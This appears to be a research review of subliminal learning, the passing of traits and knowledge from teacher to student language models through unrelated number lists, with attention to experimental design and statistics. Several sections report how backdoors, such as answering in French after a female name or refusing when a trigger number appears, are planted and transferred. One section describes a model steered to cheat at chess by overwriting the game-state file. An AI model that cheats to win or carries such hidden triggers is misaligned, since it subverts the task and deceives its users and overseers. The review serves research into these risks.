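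In this example, the two students produced 34 matches, of which 23 were with their own teacher's key. If neither student knew anything, each match would be equally likely to fall on either key. Ignoring the occasional person whom both students match, this is like getting at least 23 heads in 34 coin tosses, which happens about 3% of the time. The result is suggestive, but not strong enough to base a claim on.

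### Twelve out of a hundred

A single student's score against its own key is easy to interpret because the experimenter drew the cities at random. A student with no knowledge has a 1 in 16 chance of getting each of the 100 people right, so it gets 6.25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 1/16 × 15/16), or about 2.4. A student with 12 correct is about 2.4 standard deviations above chance. The exact binomial probability of 12 or more is 2.2%, about 1 in 45. The normal approximation gives 1 in 115, but it is inaccurate when the expected count is this low. If the student has learned something, 12 correct is roughly what it would get by knowing six people's cities and guessing the rest.

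Measuring probabilities can reveal a much smaller effect than this. Suppose the control student gives the right city a probability of 1/16, or 6.25%, and the teacher's student gains 0.1 bits per fact. Its probability for the right city is then 6.25% × 2^0.1, or about 6.7%. If both students answered questions about 100 people by sampling from their probabilities, the teacher's student would get 6.7 right on average instead of 6.25, a difference too small to notice. But the gain over those 100 people adds up to 10 bits, or 2.5% of the 400 bits that the teacher learned.

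Ten bits would also be strong evidence. For someone who knows nothing about the key, the chance of beating a uniform guess by 10 bits or more in total is at most 1 in 2^10, or 1 in 1,024, however they spread their probabilities. Because those probabilities must add up to 1, a guesser who does better than uniform under some keys must do worse under others.

That guarantee applies only against a uniform guess, and real models don't guess uniformly. Suppose the control student gives 50% probability to Rome for everyone and splits the rest equally among the other 15 cities. Its average score for the right city is then about 0.66 bits worse than a uniform guess. If training on the teacher's numbers only reduced the student's bias toward Rome, the student could gain up to 66 bits in total over the control without having learned where anybody lives.

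The swapped keys also correct for this. For each person, the experimenter subtracts the log-probability of the key B city from that of the key A city, then averages over the 100 people. The gain per fact is half the difference between the two students' averages. If each student has raised the cities in its own key by 0.1 bits relative to everything else, student A averages +0.1 and student B averages −0.1, so the gain is 0.1 bits. A general drop in Rome's probability hardly matters, because Rome is equally likely to be in either key.

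### Why one student is not enough

All of a student's answers come from the same training run, so they are not independent evidence about whether the method works. Nief and colleagues ask each student 50 questions 100 times, which gives 5,000 answers and a very precise estimate for that one student. Blank and colleagues likewise calculate some of their confidence intervals over 500 sampled answers. These intervals show how much the same student's answers would vary if it were asked again, but not how much results would vary between students.

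Results can vary widely from one student to the next. Amjith and colleagues trained three students on numbers from cat-hating teachers and asked them which animal they hated. The students named cats in 0%, 0.4% and 60% of their answers, so the average of 20% is not close to any of them. In Dubiński and colleagues' French experiment, three runs with the same settings gave rates of 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% for the names in the teacher's training data.

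Because the cities are drawn at random, a student that scores 25 almost certainly got information about the key from somewhere, even if it is the only student in the experiment. But a typical result will be closer to 8, which is well within one standard deviation of chance. Ten independent students averaging 8 would be about 2.3 standard errors above chance, but students that share a key are not fully independent, because they also share the base model's lucky guesses. Comparing the students of teacher A with those of teacher B removes that problem.

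Retraining only the student is not enough either, since most of the variation seems to come from the data. Each repeat needs its own teacher, carrier data and student. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the whole chain three times, Amjith and colleagues mostly used five training seeds, and Nief and colleagues generated data with six seeds.

In the swapped design, if the two keys make no difference, every division of the students into A and B is equally likely. With three students per key there are 20 ways to divide the six, so even a perfect separation would happen by luck 5% of the time. With five per key there are 252 ways, and the chance falls to 0.4%. Five teachers per key, each with its own dataset and student, is therefore a sensible minimum, and three is barely enough to show anything. The placebo teacher and the positive control also need repeats. If the budget runs short, it is better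 to test fewer settings than to run fewer repeats.

### Tables of many traits

Another weakness of preference experiments is that researchers can easily report only the animals that worked. According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments on Qwen2.5-7B found transfer only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. A reader who saw just those four would think the effect far more reliable than it is. Some researchers now choose a set of traits in advance, train a student for each, and test every student for every trait. The results form a table with the teacher's trait on one side and the tested trait on the other. If students pick up their own teacher's trait, the diagonal entries, where the two match, should stand out.

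Zhao and Zhong's results for 30 animals, colours and cities come from tables of this kind. Each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of the student's probability for an answer to the base model's, averaged over ten questions. Their 30 tables cover five models and several kinds of carrier data, and the diagonal often did not stand out. In 235 of the 300 city cases, another city gained more than the teacher's favourite. The favourite may still have gained in those cases, so a test that measured only the favourite could have recorded a success and missed a larger rise for another city.

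The pattern around the diagonal was more dependable. Zhao and Zhong sorted the traits into fixed groups, such as regions of the world for cities, and left out the exact matches. Traits in the teacher's group gained more than traits outside it in all 30 tables. To test whether this was due to chance, they randomly reassigned the traits to groups 100,000 times for each table and corrected for running 30 tests. The largest corrected p-value was below 0.013. They treat the test on colours as exploratory because they had introduced the colour groups to display the data. They also don't treat the 900 rankings as independent evidence, since the same traits and models recur. Each student came from a single training seed.

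For the experiment with two colours per teacher, they fixed the list of 100 pairs before training the students. They drew the pairs at random, leaving out four they had already tried, and reported the results for all 100. Fixing the list in advance and reporting every result is a simple way to guard against selective reporting, and a fact test can do the same without extra work.

An independent researcher has proposed turning such a table into a single number. The researcher models each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect for the student (some students score higher on everything), an effect for the tested trait (some traits score higher in every student) and an extra amount for entries on the diagonal. That extra amount measures the transfer. Before training any students, the researcher gives each trait to the model directly and drops the traits that don't change its behaviour.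 This filter is legitimate because it doesn't use the transfer results. Every other trait stays in the table, even if it fails to pass on.

The researcher tried this on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model with three traits, which were leanings towards business, politics and entertainment. The teacher's only influence on the training data was to determine which of two existing answers to each of 10,000 questions the student should prefer. The diagonal of the three-by-three table was higher by 0.15 on a behavioural score (p = 0.0005) and by 0.28 on a measure of internal activations (p = 0.019). The second p-value is more realistic because it is calculated from the table's nine entries, whereas the first also counts the many answers from each student as separate evidence.

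When the researcher kept one trait and varied the model's random starting weights instead, teacher-student pairs with the same starting weights did not stand out from mismatched pairs. Two of the five versions accounted for most of the transfer, both as teachers and as students. A test of only one version would have suggested a robust effect if it was one of those two, and no effect otherwise.

Tang and colleagues ran thousands of students under different training settings, so they could also have picked out the favorable ones. To avoid this, they count all the runs that beat every control student and compare that number with the counts they get after randomly reshuffling the results. For teachers and students built on the same Pythia model, 5,806 runs beat every control. In 95% of the reshufflings, no more than 258 did. Because the count covers the whole sweep, a few lucky settings can't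 produce a positive result.

The same kind of table works for facts if each teacher learns its own random key. The swapped design is the smallest case, with two keys. With five teachers and five keys, the experimenter marks every student against all five keys, which gives five scores on the diagonal and 20 off it. The 20 off-diagonal scores measure what a student gets by luck with these people and these cities. There are 120 ways to pair five students with five keys, so the correct pairing would have the highest total by chance 1 time in 120. Because the keys are random, one is easier to pass on than another only by accident, so the experimenter has much less room to choose a favourable trait than with animals.

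## Results with newly taught skills

The commenter who proposed the Arc Constant guessed that unrelated outputs could strengthen a student's existing behaviour but not teach it anything new. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested this with three abilities that the base model had to different degrees. The model had no information about the outputs of a random neural network, counted letters badly, and could write French but had no rule about when to do so. A fourth experiment tested a tendency to cheat at chess.

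### Predicting a random network

The random network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50, passes them through two layers of 16 units and returns four numbers, which the researchers rescaled and rounded. Given −4, −16, −3 and 25, it returns 5, 6, −3 and 3. There are about 104 million possible inputs, so a model can't rely on memorised examples and has to learn the function well enough to handle inputs it has never seen.

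To make the teacher, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on 50,000 inputs with their correct outputs, then tested it on 3,000 new ones. They scored it with R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions account for. For each of the four outputs,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the correct answers from their average)

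The teacher reached an average R² of 0.92 over the four outputs, and it needed all 50,000 examples to get past 0.90. R² compares a model's squared errors with the correct answers' squared distances from their average. For example, if the correct answers to three questions are 10, 0 and −10, and a model answers 6, 2 and −8, its squared errors add up to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. The correct answers' squared distances from their average of 0 add up to 200, so R² is 1 − 24/200 = 0.88. Always giving the average answer scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

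The teacher then extended 250,000 three-word lists and answered 10,000 everyday requests. The researchers removed digits and the task's wording from the text and masked the corresponding teacher probabilities. They trained a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining probabilities, applying LoRA only to the attention layers, which move information between tokens. This student had an R² of 0.38. Its answers were off by 3.73 on average, compared with 1.05 for the teacher and 5.46 for always giving the average answer.

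Simple trends predict even a random network fairly well, so a score of 0.38 doesn't by itself show that the student learned how the network works. If an output tends to rise with the second input, a model that has learned only that trend will predict the output better than guessing its average would. To measure how well such trends predict, Dubiński and colleagues fitted the best weighted sum of the four inputs to each output. This fit scored 0.27. A student that scores lower may have learned only a few rough trends, while one that scores higher has also learned some of the curves and interactions that a weighted sum leaves out.

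The main result came from the most favourable of three random networks. The researchers report the other two in an appendix.

| Network | Student's R² | Linear fit's R² | Student's average error | Linear fit's average error | Outputs on which the student beat the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 3.65 | 3.64 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 3.24 | 3.32 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 3.73 | 4.48 | 3 of 4 |

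Across the three networks, the students' average R² is 0.28 and the linear fits' is 0.27, so the evidence that students learn more than trends is weak. Some evidence comes from the second output, which a weighted sum predicts poorly and on which all three students beat the linear fit. For network 3, the student scored 0.31 on that output and the linear fit 0.08. The student of network 2 also made smaller errors on average than the linear fit, although its R² was lower. R² squares the errors, so a few large misses reduce it a lot.

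The right baseline for judging whether any new information passed from teacher to student is a predictor that always gives the average answer. All three students beat it easily. The networks' weights were random, so neither pretraining nor a side effect of fine-tuning on word lists could plausibly have produced scores above 0.2 for all three. This is strong evidence against the commenter's guess, at least when the student trains on the teacher's probabilities.

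The result was very different when a student with the same settings trained only on the teacher's text. It had an R² of 0.00 and an average error of 5.88, slightly worse than always giving the average. Yet all its answers were four numbers separated by commas, a format the base model produced in only 3 of 3,000 answers. Dubiński and colleagues count the format as subliminally learned. That may be right, but most of the carrier data consisted of short comma-separated lists, from which any student could learn to answer briefly and use commas. A control student trained on the base model's own word lists would have been a better test than the comparison they made here with the untouched base model.

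### Counting letters

In the letter-counting task, the model must count how often a given letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 uncommon English words. The correct answers to the 3,300 test questions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so always giving the same number scores 9%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 27.3%.

A teacher fine-tuned on 39,600 examples reached 97.6% accuracy and then answered 11,000 everyday requests. This time the student trained on the text of the answers rather than on probabilities, and its accuracy rose to 44.1%. A control student trained on the base model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. When the researchers restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both models, the teacher scored slightly lower, at 95.2%, but its student reached 59.8%. Because they changed both models at once, it's unclear whether the teacher's setting or the student's raised the student's score.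 A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron gained nothing from the teacher's answers, so they probably contained no ordinary hint.

This is the study's largest gain from ordinary text, but it is weak evidence of new knowledge. The base model already got more than a quarter of the questions right, so it had some procedure for counting letters, and the student may just use it more reliably.

The same is true of an earlier result on school mathematics. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of word problems with worked solutions, and then had it continue number lists. The more of these lists students were trained on, the better they did on new GSM8K problems and on harder competition problems.

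Dong and colleagues chose their controls well. One control teacher trained on solutions with the numbers replaced by random ones, and another on solutions paired with the wrong questions. Students of these teachers improved much less, so the gain depended on the teacher having seen correct mathematics. Dong and colleagues still warn against concluding that the students gained only reasoning ability, because they may partly have learned how to format an answer.

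### Prompts and steering vectors as rivals

If a prompt could make the base model do what the student does, the student might not have learned much. For letter counting, the best of several instructions told the model to scan the text one character at a time and keep count. It raised accuracy only from 27.3% to 29.8%, and adding solved examples to the prompt lowered accuracy.

For the random network, instructions stating the task and answer format gave an average error of 28.62. Describing the network's structure reduced this to 12.30, and 128 solved examples reduced it to 5.59, which is still worse than always answering with the average. These failures are unsurprising, since no description without the weights could convey the function, but they confirm that the base model had no hidden ability to compute it.

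A steering vector is a harder baseline to beat. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning with LoRA often amounts to adding one constant vector to a model's activations, and that a vector trained from scratch can have the same effect. Dubiński and colleagues used this method to train a vector of 2,048 numbers directly on each task's correct answers. They added it at one layer, at the last token of the question, and kept the model frozen. The vector had a big advantage because it was trained on 48,000 solved examples of the random network, while the student was trained on none.

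On ordinary test inputs, the vector did as well as the student. The researchers then added 0.5 to every input and recalculated the correct outputs. In a separate test, they wrote the original inputs out as English words. The table gives the R² for network 3.

| Inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in the teacher's training | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
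| Half added to each number | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector's score collapsed on both kinds of changed input, while the student kept about three quarters of its score on the half-integers and less than half on the words. Letter counting gave a similar result. The vector reached 48.8%, more than the first student but less than the attention-only one. On texts where the right count was between 11 and 15, higher than any count in the teacher's training, the attention-only student got 11.1% right and the vector got none right.

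So the student learned something broader than the vector did, but it is less clear how far this counts against the steering-vector account. The comparison covers a vector added only at the last token of the question, whereas Blank and colleagues added the vector they took from their student at every token, and they never claimed that a vector explains all of subliminal learning. The network comparison also used only the network with the strongest student, and that student scored barely above the linear fit on half-integers.

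The vector's success on ordinary inputs is surprising because it adds the same 2,048 numbers whatever the question. The model's answers still followed the inputs closely enough to score 0.39. Presumably the vector redirects calculations that the frozen model already performs on the digits in the question. A constant shift can therefore change answers in a way that depends on the question, as long as the question contains something the model can calculate with, such as −16 and 25. An invented person's name probably doesn't meet that condition.

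### Answering in French after a female name

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if the prompt mentioned a female name and in English otherwise. The training data contained 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. They made three teachers this way. On average, the teachers answered in French to 95.5% of prompts with female names from the training data and 95.1% of prompts with new female names. They never answered in French to other prompts.

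Each teacher wrote number lists, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities over about 90,000 of them. The three students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names the teacher had trained on. They never answered in French on prompts with male names or no name, even earlier in training. The rate was 20.2% with female names the teacher had not trained on, and 17.3% with a new sentence pattern for introducing the name. The small drop for new names suggests that the students learned a general rule about female names rather than a list of names.

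The rates for the teacher's own names ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students, but the probabilities varied less. The researchers measured how much more each model favoured French over English answers after female names than after male names. In log probability, this gap was 10.0, 10.5 and 15.6 for the students and 35.3, 41.5 and 49.5 for their teachers. The strongest student also had the strongest teacher, but three pairs are too few to show a relationship.

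Transfer depended heavily on which weights the researchers trained. The results above used rank-8 LoRA on the attention layers alone. With rank-8 LoRA on all layers of both models, the students answered in French at most 1.0% of the time. Rank 1 on all layers gave 3.5%. This roughly fits Feng and colleagues' finding that preferences pass more easily to students with fewer trainable weights. But they also found that each rank needs its own learning rate, so some of the failed settings might work with better tuning.

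The rule also passed through text alone, but only with far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million sampled number lists first answered in French after about 3.4 million of them. Its rate of French answers on the teacher's female names reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. It never answered in French without a female name. This result comes from one student in one run. Its teacher was also made differently, by adding a steering vector to the base model at the last token of every prompt instead of by fine-tuning. The 50-fold difference in data is therefore only a rough guide to what a student loses by training on text instead of probabilities.

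That teacher also shows that the rule requires little new knowledge. The vector was present in every prompt, yet evidently it produced French only after a female name. Wang, Engels and colleagues had seen the same thing with a model trained to make risky choices when a trigger appeared. They tentatively suggest that the vector changes which earlier tokens the last token attends to, so the model picks up a signal from the trigger if it is there, and otherwise nothing happens.

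The base model can already distinguish female names from male ones and write French, so the student has to learn only the link between the two. The link is new, since nothing in pretraining would lead a model to switch to French for women, but it contains very little information. Specifying one trigger from 64 familiar categories and one response from 64 familiar behaviours takes 12 bits, while specifying the home cities of 100 invented people takes 400.

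In an earlier experiment, a more arbitrary trigger did not pass from teacher to student. In *Can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, Sudarsh Kunnavakkam and a co-author trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". The teacher then answered ordinary requests without the trigger, and the researchers filtered out anything related to owls or mangos. The students named owls as their favourite animal more often than control students did, but "mango" had no special effect.

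The teacher probably hadn't learned a clean rule, because some of its answers mentioned owls without the trigger, and the filter removed 3% to 5% of its answers but only 1% to 2% of the control teacher's. The students may have acquired only a general liking for owls. Even so, the link between one arbitrary word and one response did not pass to the students, and that link resembles one between an invented person and a city more closely than the French rule does.

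### Cheating at chess

The chess experiment concerned a disposition rather than a skill. Qwen3.6-27B played against a chess engine that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the file that records the position. The unmodified model tried to cheat in 10.9% of games. Dubiński and colleagues searched for a steering vector that would make it cheat in nearly every game, and the steered model won 90.6% of its games. They then had the steered model write 100,000 number lists and trained three students on its probabilities.

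The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games on average and won 43.2%. Control students, trained on numbers from the unmodified model or from models steered with random vectors, cheated in at most 7.3%. The students came much closer to their teacher than students did in the French experiment, which used a similar number of lists and also trained on probabilities. The two experiments used different models and LoRA settings, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that a tendency the base model already has passes to students more easily than a new rule.

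### How a skill differs from a list of facts

The random network is as arbitrary as a list of invented facts, but a student can get partial credit for it with much less information. The linear fit needs 16 slopes, one for each pairing of an input with an output. Rounding each slope to one of eight values would probably lower the score very little, and the slopes would then take 48 bits in all. Those 48 bits would improve the student's answers to all 104 million possible questions. With 48 bits about home cities, the student would know where 12 people live but would have to guess for the other 88, because knowing some people's cities doesn't help predict anyone else's.

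The shared structure should also make a skill easier to learn. All 50,000 of the teacher's examples came from the same 420 weights, so learning from one helped with the rest. Home cities have no common structure that would help in this way.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, directly compared learning new facts with learning a new skill. The facts were random tables, each giving an output digit for every pair of input digits. The skill was working through calculations with several branches, using only tables that the student already knew. The student wrote its own answers and trained to match the teacher's probabilities for them. Averaged over four models, students solved 79.10% of calculations with a new branching structure but correctly answered 13.12% of questions about new tables. Control students scored 0.72% and 0.03%, respectively.

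Much of that gap came from the training objective. The standard objective weights mismatches by the student's own probabilities, so a student that gives the right digit almost no probability learns little from getting it wrong. When Tang and Yang weighted mismatches by the teacher's probabilities instead, recall rose to 54% in one model and 94% in another. Dubiński and colleagues already used the teacher-weighted objective, so a fact test that copies their method would avoid this problem. But Tang and Yang's students trained on questions about the same tables they were tested on, and a student that sees only number lists would get a far weaker signal about the facts.

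More data might make that signal precise enough. Dong and colleagues found that students trained on a few lists of numbers often preferred an animal related to the teacher's favourite, such as a lion instead of a tiger. The right animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 teachers with 1,000 lists, but for 14 with 40,000 lists. The blurring that the Arc Constant commenter predicted can shrink as the data grows. However, identifying one of 16 familiar animals takes only 4 bits, and nobody has shown that more data would also sharpen a signal carrying hundreds of bits.

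Tang and Yang also found that in Qwen3-4B, learning facts changed the last layers most, while learning the branching skill changed the early and middle ones. Attention-only LoRA worked best for Dubiński and colleagues' skills, but it may not be best for facts. An experimenter testing home cities should also try training all the layers, including the last ones, even though a preference can pass through a single early layer.

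## Results with memorised associations, passwords and implanted knowledge

A list of home cities, unlike a random network, has no structure that would let a student learn part of it. The closest equivalent in distillation research is a list of random labels. In June 2025, a month before the owl paper, *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) showed that students can recover memorised labels they have never seen. The paper studied distillation in general, so its carrier data was closely related to the test questions.

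### Recovering labels the student never saw

Behrens and Zdeborová used GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, with an extra output layer that sorts a text into one of 1,000 classes. They made 6,000 short texts of three random numbers each and assigned each text a random class. The teacher memorised the pairs. No rule connects a text to its class, so a model can learn the class only by training on that pair directly or through the teacher.

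The student, another GPT-2, trained on the teacher's probabilities for all 1,000 classes, but only for some of the texts. The researchers first softened these probabilities by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature of 20. For example, scores of 10, 2 and 0 normally become probabilities of 99.96%, 0.03% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 20 they become 44%, 29% and 27%, so the student can easily learn how the teacher ranks the unlikely classes. The researchers then tested the student on the texts they had left out.

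| Texts in the student's training | Texts left out | Left-out texts classified correctly | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,800 | 21% (about 1,020) | about 5 |
| 50% | 3,000 | 52% (about 1,570) | 3 |
| 80% | 1,200 | 65% (about 780) | about 1 |

Picking one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits of information. After allowing for its wrong answers, the student in the first row gained more than 6,000 bits about texts it never saw, compared with 400 bits in the home-city example. A teacher's probabilities can therefore transmit large amounts of arbitrary information, at least when the student trains on questions of the same kind.

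Another experiment shows that the students learned what the teacher had memorised, not a hidden rule. Behrens and Zdeborová trained a small transformer on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible sums in arithmetic that wraps around at 113, as hours do on a clock, and stopped before it had learned how to add. At a temperature of 10, students that saw enough of the teacher's probabilities correctly answered every sum that the teacher had trained on but that was left out of their own training. On sums that the teacher had never trained on, they did about as badly as the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, where the probabilities reveal little more than the top answer, the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had.

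### Solving for the weights

The teacher's answer about one text can reveal something about another because both answers come from the same weights. Behrens and Zdeborová worked this out exactly for a linear model. It takes d numbers as input and multiplies each by a weight, and the sum of the products is its output:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A positive output means one class and a negative output means the other. Each output the student receives gives one linear equation in the d unknown weights, so d independent equations determine the weights exactly. The student can then calculate the teacher's output for any input and recover every label the teacher memorised.

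Suppose a teacher has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs 2 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, 2). Then w₁ + w₂ = 2 and w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, so the weights must be 3 and −1. If the teacher also memorised that (1, 4) belongs to the negative class, a student can recover this from the two outputs, because 3 − 4 = −1. A student trained only on the labels would have just the signs of the first two outputs, both positive. Weights of 1 and 1 would also fit those labels, but they put (1, 4) in the positive class.

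This can expose memorised labels only if the teacher can memorise more labels than the student needs to see. A linear model can do so, since by a classical result it can memorise up to about 2d random labels. In the experiments, d was 1,600 and the student saw 80% of the teacher's outputs. The theory predicts full recovery once the teacher has memorised 2,000 labels, because 80% of 2,000 gives the student 1,600 equations. The students reached 99% accuracy on the left-out labels when the teacher had memorised about 2,020. The teacher could memorise about 3,140 before it began to make mistakes. With shorter lists, the students had too few equations to find the weights but could still do better than guessing.

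With more classes, the student can see a much smaller share of the list and still recover the rest, because each item gives it one equation per class. In tests with 2 to 50 classes, the number of items the student needed to see stayed roughly the same, while the number the teacher could memorise grew almost in proportion to the number of classes.

In networks with a hidden layer, Behrens and Zdeborová found that some students memorised the probabilities they had seen and recalled only part of the rest, while others matched the teacher exactly. Students could switch suddenly from memorising to matching during training, with accuracy on the left-out items jumping to 100%. They never saw an exact match in GPT-2.

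Number lists used as carrier data could give more equations than there are weights to solve for in many LoRA add-ons, but this helps only if the outputs depend on the weights that matter. In a model whose activations hold 2,048 numbers, each position in a text can give up to 2,048 independent outputs, so 100,000 positions could give about 200 million. Suppose the toy teacher has a third weight, and the third number in every training input is zero. No quantity of such inputs reveals anything about the third weight, so the student can't learn to answer questions that depend on it.

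The invented people's names could correspond to that third number, because they never occur in the carrier data. The separation is unlikely to be complete in a language model, since names and number lists pass through the same layers. It is still unknown how much the teacher's knowledge of a name affects the numbers it generates, and the linear argument can't settle this. The argument also assumes exact outputs, which sampled text does not provide.

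### How closely the data relates to the questions

The GPT-2 student trained on texts with the same format and the same 1,000 possible answers as the test texts. In the home-city example, this would be like giving the student the teacher's probabilities over the 16 cities for 80 of the people, then asking about the other 20. No training example contains a tested fact, but every one is the same kind of question as the test questions.

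Behrens and Zdeborová used a network with one hidden layer and 100 classes. When they removed every training example of one class, the student still recognised most of the removed examples. When they kept those examples but set the teacher's probability for that class to zero on all examples of other classes, recall of that class collapsed, while recall of the others hardly changed. So the student had learned about the class mainly from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to that class on examples of other classes.

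This result is discouraging for a fact test, because masking the city names removes the same kind of information. But it may overstate the damage, because the researchers kept the zeros as training targets, which pushed the student away from that class. If the experimenter masks the tokens in both models, as described earlier, the student gets no target for them.

In a setting where students otherwise matched the teacher exactly, accuracy on left-out items dropped sharply when the researchers zeroed only the smallest of the 100 probabilities. They suggest that the common practice of keeping only the teacher's most likely answers may prevent memorised information from transferring. The random-network skill still partly transferred when the student trained on at most 32 tokens per position, but a fact test could reasonably keep more. The later version of *Dataset Distillation for Memorized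 Data* (ICLR 2026) adds that leaking memorised information could be a privacy problem.

A student may not learn new facts even when it is asked about them directly. In addition to their random tables, Tang and Yang used 809 questions about real events in 2026. They taught the answers to a copy of Qwen3-4B, which then got 84.55% right. A student answered the same questions and was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, but its score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. This run used the student-weighted objective, which had also done badly on the random tables. On those tables, a method that mixes the student-weighted and teacher-weighted objectives token by token reached 64.3% recall, the best result for the same model.

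### Passwords in a system prompt

One researcher tested passwords in an informal experiment posted online. Like the Arc Constant, a password is arbitrary and has to be exact. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 chat model with a system prompt that listed eight passwords, each a long random code (a UUID). The student was the same model without the prompt, trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests with ready-made answers. The teacher wrote none of this text, so it could not have put a password in it.

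The researcher then asked questions such as "what is password2?" and measured the probability that the student gave to the correct code. In models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, it was no higher than for a random code that had not been in the prompt, so the student had evidently learned nothing useful about the codes. The negative log-probability stayed around 100 for both. A random UUID has 122 random bits, so guessing from the format alone would give 122 × ln 2, or about 85, assuming the usual natural logarithm.

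A reader asked whether the setup could pass on even a love of owls, and suggested that the passwords might be too long. In response, the researcher ran a second experiment on pairs of short answers, such as owl and eagle. One teacher's prompt contained owl, with eagle as the control, and another's contained eagle, with owl as the control. This is the swapped-answer design with a single question.

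Transfer was much stronger when the prompt used the words "you like" and the question was "what do you like" than when the prompt set a password and the question asked for it. Answers more relevant to the model's personality also transferred better, and larger models showed more transfer than smaller ones. The researcher concluded that subliminal learning requires some effect on the model's personality and does not transfer arbitrary content from a system prompt.

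Length can't explain the weaker result for short passwords, since choosing between two familiar words takes only one bit of information. Another possible explanation is that a password hardly changes the teacher's probabilities on unrelated requests, which would leave the student almost nothing to learn from. A model told that it likes owls might answer many everyday requests slightly differently, while a model told a password might change little unless someone asks for it. Measuring how far each prompt shifted the teacher's probabilities on the Alpaca answers would test this explanation.

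The researcher also noted that the Alpaca answers might themselves relate to numbers or animals and that no test used a different base model, so some of the transfer could be ordinary distillation. For instance, where an answer mentions birds, an owl-loving teacher might openly favour the word "owl". The passwords were also in the prompt and not in the teacher's weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about knowledge acquired by fine-tuning.

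### Exam answers through number lists

In the published experiment closest to the full design, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*) fine-tuned one Qwen and one Gemma teacher on the answers to GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions. The test questions were among those the teachers had trained on. Each teacher then continued number lists and answered everyday requests from the public dataset Dolly. Students trained on 3,000 examples of one kind or the other, using either the text or the teacher's probabilities. Each student was either the same model as its teacher or a smaller one from the same family.

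Students that trained on the text of number lists scored 29.42% on average, up from 26.25% before training, and all four improved. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the exam passed through the numbers. This evidence is weak. A model that guesses on the 198-question test gets about 49.5 answers right, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The average gain from number lists was about six questions, and every student was still close to the guessing rate.

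The researchers also trained students of a clean teacher, which had not seen the exam, but only for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers. That Qwen model got 52 right before any of this training.

| Student's training data | Student of the clean teacher | Student of the exam-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, text | 56 | 59 |
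| Number lists, probabilities | 56 | 58 |
| Everyday answers, text | 52 | 62 |
| Everyday answers, probabilities | 51 | 59 |

Students trained on number lists from the exam-trained teacher answered two or three more questions correctly than the comparison students. With everyday answers the gaps were eight and ten questions, but two students guessing independently would often differ by about nine. Most of the results come from a single training run. The only controlled comparison also lacks the shared starting weights that help subliminal learning most, because the student has 0.6 billion parameters and the teacher has 1.7 billion.

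The gains were clearer on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. After training on number lists, the small Qwen student scored 56.31% with the exam-trained teacher and 47.44% with the clean one, a difference of 104 out of 1,172 questions. But this time the teacher had trained on questions that weren't in the test, so the student can't have received the answers. It may have become better at science, or only at answering multiple-choice questions. A teacher trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled would help to show which, as Dong and colleagues' control teachers did for mathematics. The Gemma students' scores hardly changed, possibly because those models already did well.

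Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how much knowledge of exam answers survives distillation. In *Data Laundering* (2024), some of the same researchers trained small classifiers on artificial intermediate data and suggested that the data's format alone might be enough to carry knowledge of a test. In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo et al. (2026) found that distillation mostly removes the advantage of having seen the test, with rare exceptions. The advantage persisted more when they made the training data less like the test data.

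Mansurov and colleagues also tested an arbitrary link, a backdoor that made their teachers refuse any request containing a trigger such as the number 86465. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of requests with the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text refused 1.72% of these requests on average, against 2.19% for the untrained models, so the backdoor did not pass to them. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities refused 20.47%.

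The highest rate, 85.5%, does not show subliminal learning. The trigger in that case consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", which the researchers chose because they occurred often in the carrier data. The student therefore probably trained on requests that contained parts of the trigger, with the teacher's raised probability of refusing visible in the training data. More interestingly, a Gemma student trained on the probabilities for number lists refused 35% of requests containing 86465, compared with 5.5% for the untrained model. The lists should have contained no five-digit numbers, although they could have contained pieces of the trigger. The refusal rate for the other random number, 19152, was only 16%, and each figure comes from one run.

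### What nobody has tested yet

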